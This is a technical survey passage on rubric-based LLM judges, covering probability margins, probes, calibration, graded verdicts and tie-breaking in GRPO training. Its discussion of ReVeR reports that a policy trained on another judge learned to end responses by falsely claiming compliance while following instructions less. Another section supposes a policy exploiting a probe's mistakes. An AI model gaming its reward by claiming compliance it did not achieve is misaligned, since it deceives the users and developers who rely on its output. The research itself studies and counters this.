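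*Cherry-pick Override* reports an extreme case, in which the chosen verdict's probability was nearly 1 in each of 279 responses (median 1.000, minimum 0.99998). The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote its reasoning and then chose one of four verdicts, a format the paper returned to after the single-letter format failed. In 57 of the responses, the judge picked a side when the correct label was "conflicting evidence", and "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens in any of them.

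If a rubric judge behaved like this, two responses that tie under hard aggregation would get margin scores at most 0.00004 apart. That would technically break the tie, and GRPO would still amplify the gap. The number of ties a method breaks is therefore a poor measure of how much information it adds.

The effect is usually milder. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had four models score responses from 1 to 9, with and without writing a short explanation first. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured the spread of the score probabilities as a standard deviation. On RewardBench, explanations reduced the spread from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama 3.1 8B.

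The table shows how often these two judges put the better response first, with half credit for ties. "Top score" means the single most likely number.

| Judge | Top score, with explanation | Top score, without | Expected value, with explanation | Expected value, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |

Dropping the explanation helped expected values much more than top scores, with average gains of 6.5 and 1.4 points across all four models. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried only one prompt for explanations in each setting, and a better prompt might have hurt performance less. Explanations still helped the smaller models name the better of two responses.

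The same paper tests other ways to summarize the probabilities, such as the median, or an expected value reduced according to how far the score might fall below it. The reduced version was more accurate than the plain expected value by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama. A single pass/fail criterion has no comparable alternatives, because one number already describes the whole distribution.

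Jiang and colleagues' prompt asks for an explanation before each true/false value, so their margins are measured where this narrowing should occur. The judge fills in one form for all criteria, so each probability also depends on the explanations and verdicts above it. The probabilities still separated many tied responses, but whether they ranked them correctly needs to be tested separately.

The narrowing follows from what the developer is reading. After an explanation $e$, the verdict position gives the probability of a pass *given that explanation*. The judge's overall probability is an average over all the explanations it might have written:

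$$P(\text{true}) = \sum_e P(e)\, P(\text{true} \mid e).$$

Suppose 60% of the explanations the judge might write about notice A conclude that it advises storing water, and 40% conclude that it doesn't. Once the judge has written an explanation, its verdict is nearly certain, so a single run gives a probability close to 0 or 1, even though the overall probability is 0.6. To estimate the overall probability, the developer has to run the judge several times and average the results.

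Asking for the verdict first avoids this. The judge can still explain afterwards, but its explanation will justify whichever verdict it has already given. The verdict also can't benefit from anything the judge would have worked out while writing the explanation. In one of Zhang and colleagues' medical settings, ordinary verdicts tied twice as often without explanations.

Probabilities can crowd toward 0 and 1 even when the judge gives its verdict straight after the prompt, without an explanation. In Gulati and Wunder's tests of such judges, 68% to 96% of the probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, depending on the model and dataset. Mathematics answers are right or wrong, so this may be less common for criteria such as politeness. Exact repeats were also common in some tests. In one, 1,319 answers had only 144 distinct values. Across the tests, the most common value occurred 17 to 173 times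 among roughly 1,300 to 4,900 answers. A rubric score combines several such values, which should make exact ties rarer.

### When the probabilities are hidden

A developer who runs an open model can read every token's probability. A company's interface may return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, often 20, or none at all. The limit of 20 hardly matters for true/false verdicts. When Gulati and Wunder discarded everything below the top 20, their measure of how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones changed by less than 0.0001. Access to the same model's probabilities can also depend on the hosting service. *Cherry-pick Override* had to switch services for GPT-OSS-120B because the first didn't provide them.

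Repeated sampling can estimate a judge's probabilities when they aren't available directly. GPT-4's interface did not provide token probabilities in 2023, so Liu, Iter and colleagues had the model answer 20 times with randomness turned on and used the frequency of each score as an estimate of its probability. If a judge outputs "true" in 12 of 20 runs, the estimate is 0.6. When the judge writes a new explanation each time, the frequency also approximates the average over explanations in the formula above, whereas a single reading of the verdict token's probability reflects only one explanation.

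The estimates are coarse. Twenty runs can only produce multiples of 0.05, and the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/20}$, or about 0.11 at $p = 0.6$. High probabilities are also hard to tell apart. On the date and time criterion, where A's pass probability is 0.97 and B's is 0.99, both notices would pass all 20 runs, and so tie, about 44% of the time.

The full rubric does better because errors on different criteria partly cancel. With 20 independent verdicts per criterion, the gap between the two notices' average probabilities would have a standard error of about 0.034, against a true gap of 0.067, so B would come out ahead roughly 97% of the time. This sampling takes 100 verdicts per notice, or 1,600 for a GRPO group of 16, compared with 80 when reading the token probabilities.

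## Testing whether the probabilities order tied responses correctly

Adding a tiny random number to every score would break nearly all ties, but it would favor the better response only half the time. Probability-based scoring is worth using only if it favors the better response more often than that.

Jiang and colleagues tested this with their trained judge on the labeled pairs from InfoBench and IFBench. They grouped the pairs by whether hard aggregation had tied them, ordered them correctly or ordered them wrongly. They then rescored all the pairs using probability margins and counted how many in each group were now ordered correctly. As a control, they repeated this with random probabilities in place of the judge's.

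| Benchmark and result under hard aggregation | Pairs | Correct with the judge's probabilities | Correct with random probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoBench, tied | 140 | 98 | 63 |
| InfoBench, correct | 312 | 305 | 160 |
| InfoBench, wrong | 36 | 5 | 12 |
| IFBench, tied | 115 | 68 | 67 |
| IFBench, correct | 255 | 234 | 130 |
| IFBench, wrong | 74 | 13 | 38 |

On InfoBench, the judge's probabilities ordered 70% of the ties correctly, compared with 45% for random probabilities. On IFBench, they ordered 59% correctly, compared with 58% for random probabilities, a difference of one tie.

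Jiang and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from meaningful confidence rather than arbitrary tie-breaking, but their main argument relies on pairs that were not tied. They argue that random probabilities spoil about half of the decisions that were already correct, while the judge's probabilities preserve most of them. Using random probabilities discards the verdicts and orders every pair by chance. The judge's probabilities usually agree with its verdicts, so they would preserve most correct decisions even if they were useless for breaking ties.

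### A fairer baseline

Random tie-breaking keeps the hard score and uses a coin flip only when two responses tie. The table compares this baseline with the alternatives. All its figures are calculated from the published counts, and the coin-flip row gives the expected result.

| Scoring rule | InfoBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random probabilities for every pair | 48.2% | 52.9% |
| Hard score, coin flip on ties | 78.3% | 70.4% |
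| Judge's probabilities for every pair | 83.6% | 70.9% |
| Hard score, judge's probabilities on ties | 84.0% | 72.7% |

Using the judge's probabilities instead of coin flips improves results by about 5 points on InfoBench but only half a point on IFBench. On the IFBench ties alone, it orders 10.5 more pairs correctly than coin flips would on average. Most of that gain is lost on the other pairs, where using the probabilities changes 21 decisions from correct to wrong and only 13 from wrong to correct.

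Probabilities can overturn a hard score. In the tenant rubric, suppose the judge gives notice C a 0.55 probability of meeting the criterion on naming a contact and notice D a probability of 0.45, so C passes and D fails. If their other verdicts are the same, C wins under hard aggregation. But if the judge gives D a probability 0.04 higher on each of the two hard rules, D gains 0.24 weighted points there and loses only 0.10 on the contact, so D wins when the weighted probabilities are summed. Using probabilities only to break ties prevents such reversals.

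The InfoBench result is very unlikely to be luck, since a fair coin would order 98 or more of 140 ties correctly less than once in 100,000 tries. On IFBench, a coin would do as well as the judge about 3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's true success rate on IFBench ties runs from about 50% to 68%. For total accuracy, the gain over coin flips has a margin of error of about 2.7 points on InfoBench and 3.5 points on IFBench. The IFBench data are therefore compatible with a modest gain, no gain or a small loss.

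The advantage of using probabilities only on ties is also uncertain. Across both benchmarks, using them on untied pairs made 28 correct decisions wrong and 18 wrong decisions correct. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five.

In their main comparison, Jiang and colleagues report accuracies of 82.1% on InfoBench and 68.2% on IFBench for the same scorer. These are 1.5 and 2.7 points below the totals from the tie experiment. Their judge's output is partly random, so the differences could come from using different runs. Still, the 2.7-point difference on IFBench is several times larger than the half-point gain over coin flips on that benchmark.

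The result may not carry over to an ordinary prompted judge. Jiang and colleagues had trained their judge with rewards for scoring preferred responses higher, with scores derived from probability margins. They don't report the same experiment for the judge before this training.

### Verdicts, probabilities and hidden states

Xie and colleagues compared three ways of getting a judgment on each criterion from small Qwen3 models. The first used the model's written verdict, and the second used its yes/no probability.

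The third method used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden state (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). Xie and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained the probe to predict GPT-4o's verdict on each criterion. The probe outputs a probability that the response meets the criterion.

The researchers tested the methods on two datasets, treating GPT-4o's verdicts as correct. PointRubric, their test set, has six criteria per rubric. RaR-Science-Static has 1,500 science questions, each with two answers and 6 to 11 criteria.

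The table gives weighted accuracy for PointRubric and macro-F1 for the science questions. An F1 score combines the share of a judge's passes that are right with the share of true passes it finds. Macro-F1 averages this score with the same score calculated for fails, so a judge can't do well by passing everything.

| Model size | PointRubric: verdict | PointRubric: probability | PointRubric: probe | Science: verdict | Science: probability | Science: probe |
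|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The probe did best at every model size, and probabilities always beat written verdicts. On PointRubric, the differences shrank as model size increased, and all three methods were within three points of each other at 8 billion parameters. On the science questions, the probe on the smallest model beat the largest model's probabilities.

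One science question asks for the main process that releases energy in stars. The answer is "Conversion of hydrogen into helium via nuclear fusion", but one criterion also requires it to explain that fusion converts mass into energy. The 1.7B model's written verdict was a pass on this criterion, but its probe and GPT-4o both gave a fail. Across 4,518 decisions on the science questions, the probe alone was right in 33.0% and the written verdict alone in 7.8%.

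The probe had the advantage of learning from labeled examples. Xie and colleagues gave the written verdicts a similar advantage by fine-tuning the language models on GPT-4o's verdicts. For the 1.7B model, fine-tuning raised the written verdicts to 0.902 on PointRubric, above the original model's probe. On the science questions, the fine-tuned model's written verdicts reached only 0.708, so the labels don't fully explain the probe's lead there.

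The choice of cutoff may explain some of the rest. Xie and colleagues chose the probe's cutoff between pass and fail using separate labeled data, but fixed the cutoff for probabilities at 0.5. The 1.7B model's written verdicts were much too lenient on the science questions, with wrong passes in 33.7% of all decisions and wrong fails in 4.2%. If its probabilities were also too high, a higher cutoff could have corrected many errors without changing how the probabilities rank responses on any criterion.

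For this reason, the table doesn't show how well the probabilities would break ties. Xie and colleagues did test the 1.7B probe on pairs of responses with unequal GPT-4o scores, and it ordered 92.4% correctly on PointRubric and 88.8% on the science questions. They give no equivalent figures for yes/no probabilities. The probe still produced 287 exact ties on PointRubric, each of which received half credit. Xie and colleagues don't explain these ties, but probabilities that round to exactly 0 or 1 could cause them.

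GPT-4o's verdicts are also an imperfect standard. A human annotator who checked 600 of them on PointRubric agreed with 90.9% by weight. Disagreements were concentrated in criteria such as completeness and clarity, which responses can meet to different degrees.

### Training policies with the small judges

Xie and colleagues then used the judges as reward models to train Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO. They used 1,600 science prompts, with four responses per prompt, and changed only the judge between runs. For the probes, the reward was the weighted average of their probabilities. GPT-4o scored each trained policy's responses to 100 other prompts.

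| Judge used for the reward | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

Every judge improved the policy substantially. The 1.7B probe gave the best result and needed less than a tenth of the judging time of the 8B written verdicts. In a blind comparison on 100 prompts, a human annotator preferred the policy trained with this probe on 72 and the untrained policy on 6. The trained policy also scored 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, up from 33.5% before training.

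The differences between judges are less certain. The intervals for the 1.7B probe and the 8B written verdicts overlap considerably. They also reflect only the choice of test prompts, and each judge had a single training run, so another run could change the ranking. The experiment didn't train a policy on yes/no probabilities, so it doesn't directly test Jiang and colleagues' scoring rule.

The 8B probe was the most accurate probe on the fixed answers but produced the worst trained policy. Xie and colleagues suggest saturation as a possible reason. At the end of training, they examined eight groups of four responses for each of three judges.

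| Judge | Average reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with all rewards above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |

The 8B probe gave all the responses nearly the same reward, so Xie and colleagues argue that GRPO had little to learn from. But GRPO normalizes rewards, so even differences of 0.0005 produce full-strength updates. This saturation would then harm training mainly because GRPO would learn from differences too small to be meaningful.

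Saturation could also be a result of training rather than the cause of the poor policy. A policy that had learned to exploit the 8B probe's mistakes would get rewards near 1 whatever the quality of its answers. GPT-4o's average score of 0.506 for this policy fits that explanation, although it comes from different prompts. Rewards from earlier in training would help distinguish the two explanations.

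Continuous scores do not guarantee a useful spread. In these groups, pass/fail verdicts from the 8B model separated the responses more than either probe's probabilities did.

### Confidence is different from degree

A judge's probability measures its confidence that a response meets a criterion. A reader choosing between two responses that both pass may care more about how well each one meets it. Suppose the criterion is that a water shutoff notice advises tenants to store water. One notice might say "please store some water", while another explains how much each household will need for drinking and flushing. The judge could be 99% sure that both meet the criterion, although the second gives much better advice.

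Suppose a response meets a criterion to degree $q$, and a pass requires at least $c$. If the judge's estimate of $q$ has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$, its probability of a pass is

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{q-c}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability rises with the degree, but it flattens out once the response is well past the cutoff. A response that exceeds the cutoff by one standard deviation has a probability of 0.84. At two standard deviations it is 0.977, and at three it is 0.999. The last step is as large an improvement in quality as the one before, but it adds only about 0.02 to the score.

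Differences in $s$ can also separate responses of equal quality. If two notices both exceed the cutoff by 0.2, but $s$ is 0.1 for one and 0.4 for the other, their probabilities are 0.98 and 0.69. This could happen if the second notice gives the same advice in the middle of a long paragraph. A tenant might also prefer the clearer notice, but the criterion is not about clarity.

Confidence is the right quantity for ordering tied responses on a hard rule, because if the judge passes both but is less sure about one, that one is more likely to have broken the rule. InfoBench labels come from the constraints that each response violates, which may be one reason the probabilities worked well there. Jiang and colleagues don't separate hard rules from principles in their counts, and they report the experiment only for InfoBench and IFBench, so it is unclear how well the probabilities break ties when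 the better response is simply better written.

### Calibration

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the criteria are met. Of the criteria to which it gives an 80% chance, about 80% should be met.

To test the probabilities, a developer needs correct labels for individual criteria, ideally from people. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on small models that check answers against a reference, describes the usual method. The developer groups the judge's predictions into bins by probability, then compares each bin's average probability with its fraction of correct cases. If the predictions between 0.9 and 1 average 0.96 but responses meet only 80% of those criteria, the judge is overconfident by 16 percentage points in that bin.

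A common summary averages these gaps across bins:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{average probability}_b - \text{fraction met}_b\right|,$$

where bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions.

Calibration lets the rubric score be read as an expected value. If $p_k$ is the true chance that a response meets criterion $k$, the weighted average of the $p_k$ is the expected weighted share of criteria met, even if the criteria are correlated. The score can't be read this way if the judge is overconfident.

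Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing the log-odds of each probability by a constant $\tau$ fitted on labeled data. Values of $\tau$ above 1 pull probabilities toward 0.5. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, the model's probabilities were already reasonably well calibrated, and a $\tau$ of 1.75 made their calibration almost perfect.

The correction never changes the order of two responses on a single criterion, but it can change their order on a whole rubric. Suppose a rubric has two equally weighted criteria, and two responses tie by passing both. The first response has probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60, and the second has 0.80 on each. Before the correction, the second ranks higher, with an average of 0.800 against 0.795. With a $\tau$ of 1.75, the averages become 0.745 for the first and 0.688 for the second, so the first ranks higher.

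Calibration alone doesn't make a judge useful. If responses meet 70% of all criteria, a judge that always answers 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but ties every response. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) tests the ordering. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case that meets the criterion gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen case that doesn't, with ties counted as half. Gulati and Wunder leave bare verdicts out of their main AUROC comparison because verdicts produce so many ties and discard most of the ranking information.

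Token probabilities can be poorly calibrated even in a strong model. Landesberg had GPT-5 compare pairs of responses and measured its confidence in several ways. The average calibration error was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 when the prompt asked the model to state the probability that one response was better. These were pairwise judgments, so the errors may differ for rubric criteria. Stated probabilities could also bring back ties if the judge tends to output round numbers, as other judges do when scoring.

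A calibration check can also become outdated during training. The judge may be calibrated on the original policy's responses but overconfident about responses the policy later learns to write. A developer would need to label new responses during training to detect this.

### Ties that are correct

In every test so far, the goal was to break the tie. But sometimes two responses are equally good, and a score that puts one far above the other is wrong.

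Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, included a test of this in their reward model benchmark. Its Ties subset has 102 prompts with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score combines two requirements. First, every correct answer must score higher than every wrong one. Second, the gap between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones:

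$$\min(\text{correct}) - \max(\text{wrong}) > \max(\text{correct}) - \min(\text{correct}).$$

If "red" scores 0.98, "violet" 0.90 and the wrong answer "pink" 0.85, the first requirement is met but the second is not, because violet is only 0.05 above pink while red is 0.08 above violet. Accurate pass/fail verdicts meet both requirements, since every correct answer scores 1 and every wrong one 0. Probability-based scoring meets them only if the judge's confidence varies little among the correct answers.

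Malik and colleagues explain the second requirement in terms of training. A policy should get a stronger signal to be correct than to favor one correct answer over another. Favoring one correct answer would reduce the diversity of its responses.

Good performance elsewhere doesn't guarantee a good score on the Ties subset. The best model overall in their 2025 results, a Skywork reward model, scored 84.1 on the whole benchmark and 81.2 on Ties, while a judge called LMUnit scored 90.6 on Ties. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.1 on recognizing on-topic answers but 67.2 on Ties. Training data can greatly affect the Ties score. One reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.4 when trained on one preference dataset, 56.0 when trained on another, and 87.6 when trained on both.

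Evaluations of rubric judges often omit this subset. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of reward modeling, excludes it because it doesn't fit the evaluation setting. Jiang and colleagues use only two other parts of RewardBench 2, so their results don't show whether probability-based scoring preserves correct ties.

Researchers in machine translation have developed an accuracy measure that gives credit for correct ties. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, studied how well automatic scores agree with expert ratings of translations. In their English–German data, the experts' ratings tied in 53% of pairs, most often because neither translation had any errors. Their measure is

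$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs that the humans and the scorer order the same way, and $D$ is the number they order in opposite ways. $T_{hm}$ is the number of pairs that both the humans and the scorer tie, $T_h$ the number that only the humans tie, and $T_m$ the number that only the scorer ties.

Some older measures ignore human ties and count every tie by the scorer as an error. Deutsch and colleagues show that a scorer can improve its result on one such measure just by breaking ties at random. For the MaTESe system, this raised the correlation from −0.459 to about 0.15. Under the new measure, random tie-breaking can also lower the result, because it removes ties that match the human ratings.

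The new measure needs data in which people can rate two responses as equal. Every pair in Jiang and colleagues' tie experiment has a preferred response, so $T_h$ and $T_{hm}$ are both zero and the formula counts every tie as an error. A fuller test would add pairs that people consider equally good and report how often the scorer keeps them tied.

Continuous scores almost never tie exactly, so Deutsch and colleagues treat two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold. They choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the test data. A threshold that works for one dataset may not work for another, especially if human ties are much more common in one of them. Thresholds can also produce inconsistent rankings. With a threshold of 0.05, a score of 0.84 ties with both 0.80 and 0.88, but 0.80 and 0.88 don't tie.

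Because human ties are so common, accuracy also needs a baseline. On the English–German data, labeling every pair a tie gave 53.4% accuracy, while the best system reached 60.5%. Deutsch and colleagues therefore recommend reporting separately how well a scorer recognizes ties and how well it orders the other pairs.

GRPO amplifies small score differences between equally good responses. Suppose a group contains three correct answers, red, green and violet, with scores of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90, and a wrong answer with a score of 0.05. Their advantages are about +0.65, +0.63, +0.45 and −1.73, so training reinforces all three correct answers. If the fourth answer is instead "orange", which is also correct and scores 0.97, violet's advantage falls to about −1.72. Training then discourages violet about as strongly as it discouraged the wrong answer. A scorer can meet both of RewardBench 2's requirements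 and still cause this, because they limit the spread among correct answers only relative to the gap between correct and wrong answers.

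## Other ways to separate tied responses

A developer who can't read or doesn't trust a judge's token probabilities can separate tied responses in other ways. Some methods get more detail from the judge. Others combine the same pass/fail verdicts differently, which only helps when the tied responses have different verdicts on individual criteria.

### Graded verdicts

The simplest change is to allow partial credit. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the judge answer "yes", "part" or "no" on each criterion, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Suppose notice A doesn't name a contact person but tells tenants to call "the office". The judge could mark that criterion "part", which would raise A from 8/9 to 8.5/9 and put it ahead of B.

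Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, and a response independently gets "yes" on each with probability 0.7, "part" with 0.2 and "no" with 0.1. Two such responses tie with probability 0.19. That would rise to 0.27 if the judge had to mark every "part" as "no", and to 0.46 if it had to mark every "part" as "yes".

Weng and colleagues combine these grades with an overall rating from 0 to 10 and with programs that check requirements such as length. On RewardBench 2, the combination raised one Qwen judge's average score from 66.3 to 78.1. The judge's score on the Ties subset, which tests whether equally correct answers get similar scores, rose from 71.5 to 89.1. So a finer score doesn't have to separate equally good answers, although these figures don't show how much the middle grade contributed.

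Zhang and colleagues tested a finer scale on its own, comparing true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and the share of uniform groups in seven of them.

GPT-OSS-120B then graded each trained policy on two tests. Policies trained on ratings had the higher average score in 10 of the 16 comparisons. If each comparison were a coin flip, ratings would win at least 10 about 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence that ratings work better. Ratings did better in seven of the eight comparisons with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, but in only three of eight with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The average gain with the stronger judge was about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

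Ratings were not consistently more accurate than true/false verdicts. Zhang and colleagues treated the majority verdict of three larger models as correct. By that standard, GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings in all four of its settings, even though its ratings helped most in training. One possible explanation is that accuracy depends on whether the judge is right that a response meets a criterion, while GRPO also uses differences between two responses that both meet it. Ratings were more repeatable than true/false verdicts in seven of eight settings.

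### Explanations and separate calls

The order of the judge's output affected training too. Zhang and colleagues compared having the judge explain its verdict beforehand, afterwards, or not at all. Explaining it afterwards produced the best test score, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 comparisons, including all eight with the small Qwen judge. They suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then base its verdict on it. However, verdict-first judging made both judges more lenient, and no order consistently reduced ties.

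Marking all criteria in one call (batching), which usually increases ties, gave the better test score in only 6 of 16 comparisons. It also made verdicts less accurate in 7 of 8 settings. Batching made the Qwen judge more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle positions of the rubric, while GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Batching is therefore a more reasonable way to reduce the number of calls when the judge is strong.

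### What pass/fail verdicts hide

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, argues on theoretical grounds for keeping at least three grades. Cole treats a verdict as a comparison between a hidden score and a fixed cutoff. With a cutoff of 6, a response with a hidden score of 7 passes and one with 5 fails. Doubling every score's distance from the cutoff changes the 7 to 8 and the 5 to 4, but both verdicts stay the same. Pass/fail verdicts therefore can't show that a policy's good responses have improved while its bad ones have become worse.

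A third grade adds a second cutoff. Suppose a score of at least 6 counts as "fully met" and a score of at least 4 but below 6 counts as "partly met". The response that fell from 5 to just under 4 would then drop a grade.

Cole proves a stronger result for scores that follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. If the scores on a criterion have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share above a cutoff $\tau$ is

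$$P(\text{score} > \tau) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu-\tau}{\sigma}\right).$$

A single pass rate determines only the ratio $(\mu-\tau)/\sigma$. With a cutoff of 6, a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1 give a pass rate of 84%, and so do a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. With a second cutoff at 4, the first policy leaves the criterion entirely unmet in 0.1% of responses and the second in 2.3%. More generally, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the ratios for a lower cutoff $\tau_1$ and an upper cutoff $\tau_2$. Subtracting one from the other gives

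$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{a_1-a_2},$$

and the mean follows. Under this model, two cutoffs are enough to recover both quantities, so a fourth grade isn't needed for that purpose.

With any finite number of grades, a score can change without moving to a different grade. More seriously, even continuous scores can't be used to distinguish real improvement from a flattering style that raises the score on every criterion in proportion to how strongly that criterion reflects general quality. Cole constructed two hypothetical policies for mathematics problems whose predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Each of the 2,187 possible patterns of grades on seven criteria with three grades each was equally common under both policies. Only outside evidence, such as correct answers, could tell them apart. Four searches for a naturally occurring policy with exactly this property found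 none.

The Gaussian model approximately fitted two sets of mathematics and science problems but failed on HealthBench, the only open-ended benchmark of the three. On HealthBench, it predicted changes in the verdicts worse than assuming no change. Cole studies how to detect changes in a policy, which is a different problem from ranking two responses. But even without the Gaussian assumption, responses with the same verdict can have very different hidden scores, which is the useful point for ties.

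### Hard rules first

A scorer can also use a finer scale for principles alone. ReVeR, the scorer introduced in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, gives each hard rule 0 or 1 and each principle a whole number from 0 to 100. Its score is

$$S = h + \frac{g}{101},$$

where $h$ is the number of hard rules the response meets and $g$ is its average principle score. The second term can't exceed 100/101. Meeting one more hard rule adds 1, which always outweighs any advantage on principles. Principles therefore affect the order only when two responses meet the same number of hard rules. Dividing by 100 instead of 101 would allow perfect principles to equal a missing hard rule, which would create a new tie.

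The table applies the formula to four tenant notices with invented principle scores. The last column gives each notice's advantage if the four form a GRPO group.

| Notice | Hard rules met | Average principle score | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 63 | 2.62 | +1.10 |
| A | 2 | 57 | 2.56 | +0.90 |
| Curt but complete | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | −0.98 |
| Polished, with no date | 1 | 100 | 1.99 | −1.01 |

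Best-of-N would never choose the undated notice over the curt one. But GRPO also uses the gaps between scores, and here it would discourage the two notices almost equally. The formula ensures that hard rules come first in the ranking, but the training signal to obey them can still be weak.

On the 41–42% of benchmark pairs that tied on hard rules, the average principle score favored the preferred response in 58–59% of cases. Breaking ties this way instead of by coin flip adds about 3.5 percentage points to accuracy over all pairs. The judge had been trained for the task, and its principle scores took more than 90 distinct values, without the crowding on round numbers seen in prompted judges. But the scores of preferred and rejected responses overlapped heavily. With the first version of the rubric writer, 28% of the principle scores given to rejected responses were 80 or above.

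Principles did worse on the instruction-following part of RubricBench, where ReVeR was right 75.8% of the time when hard rules decided a pair and 43.4% of the time when principles did. Principles decided 35% of the pairs, which came from only 123 prompts, so the 43.4% is compatible with guessing.

### Programs for mechanical criteria

Some ties come from scoring mistakes that a program could prevent. ReVeR's judge can write and run up to three short Python programs per response to count words, find forbidden terms or check a format. It judges criteria such as relevance by reading the response.

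In one example, a user asks for a college recommendation in which the letter "p" appears at least 15 times. One response has 16 and the other has 13. ReVeR counted the letters with a program and preferred the first response in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, a pairwise judge with the same rule in its rubric but no program to check it, preferred the second in all six of its runs.

Programs can also prevent a policy from earning credit by claiming to have followed instructions, because such a claim can influence a judge that only reads the response but can't change a word count. When the researchers trained a policy with GRPO on Rubric-ARM's judgments, 56 of its 541 responses on one instruction-following test ended by explicitly claiming compliance, compared with 1 before training. The share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Policies trained on ReVeR's scores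 made at most two such claims.

In the training data, 29% of program calls ended in an error or a timeout. ReVeR's judge can repair a failed program within its limit of three, and it counts a requirement as unmet if there isn't enough evidence.

### Breaking ties can make a rubric worse

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* also describes using reinforcement learning to reward the rubric writer for separating responses. A rubric received a reward of 1 if the preferred response scored higher and 0 if the responses tied or the preferred one scored lower.

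In response, the rubric writer used fewer hard rules and more principles. On RubricBench's chat prompts, hard rules fell from 48% to 38% of criteria, and ties fell from 3.5% to 0.9% of pairs. ReVeR's average accuracy over eleven tests rose from 68.1% to 69.1%.

At the same time, the rubrics became less like those written by experts. Their F1 score for agreement with expert criteria fell from 32.1 to 27.0 on chat and from 46.3 to 38.1 on instruction following. They lost some explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and many of the new principles were general qualities such as accuracy. A rubric can therefore produce few ties and improve preference accuracy even though it has moved away from what the user asked for.

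### Learning what each verdict reveals

Notices A and B have different verdicts, so they could be separated without asking the judge anything more. Item response theory, the educational-testing model mentioned earlier, does this by estimating how informative each verdict is. Two students who each solve one of two problems may deserve different estimates of ability if one solved the hard problem and the other solved the easy one.

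Yazdani and colleagues apply the idea to rubrics under the name Rubric Response Theory. Each response has a hidden quality $z$. Each criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$, the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of passing, and a discrimination $a_j$, which determines how sharply that chance rises with quality. The probability of a pass is

$$P_j = F\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big),$$

where $F$ is an S-shaped curve. A small neural network predicts difficulty and discrimination from the text of the request and the criterion. The score is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts, starting from an assumption that qualities are normally distributed around zero. Without that assumption, a response that passed every criterion would have an infinite score.

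The choice of curve determines which ties the method can break. If $F$ is the logistic function, the best estimate of $z$ satisfies

$$\sum_j a_j v_j = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big) + \frac{z}{s^2},$$

where $v_j$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and $s^2$ is the assumed variance of quality. The verdicts appear only on the left, and the right side always rises with $z$. Two responses with the same left side must therefore have the same $z$. If every discrimination is 1, the left side is just the number of criteria passed, so equal pass counts always tie, whatever the difficulties.

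With the Gaussian curve $\Phi$, a verdict's influence also depends on the criterion's difficulty, and grows as that difficulty moves away from the response's quality. Passing a very hard criterion or failing a very easy one therefore counts most.

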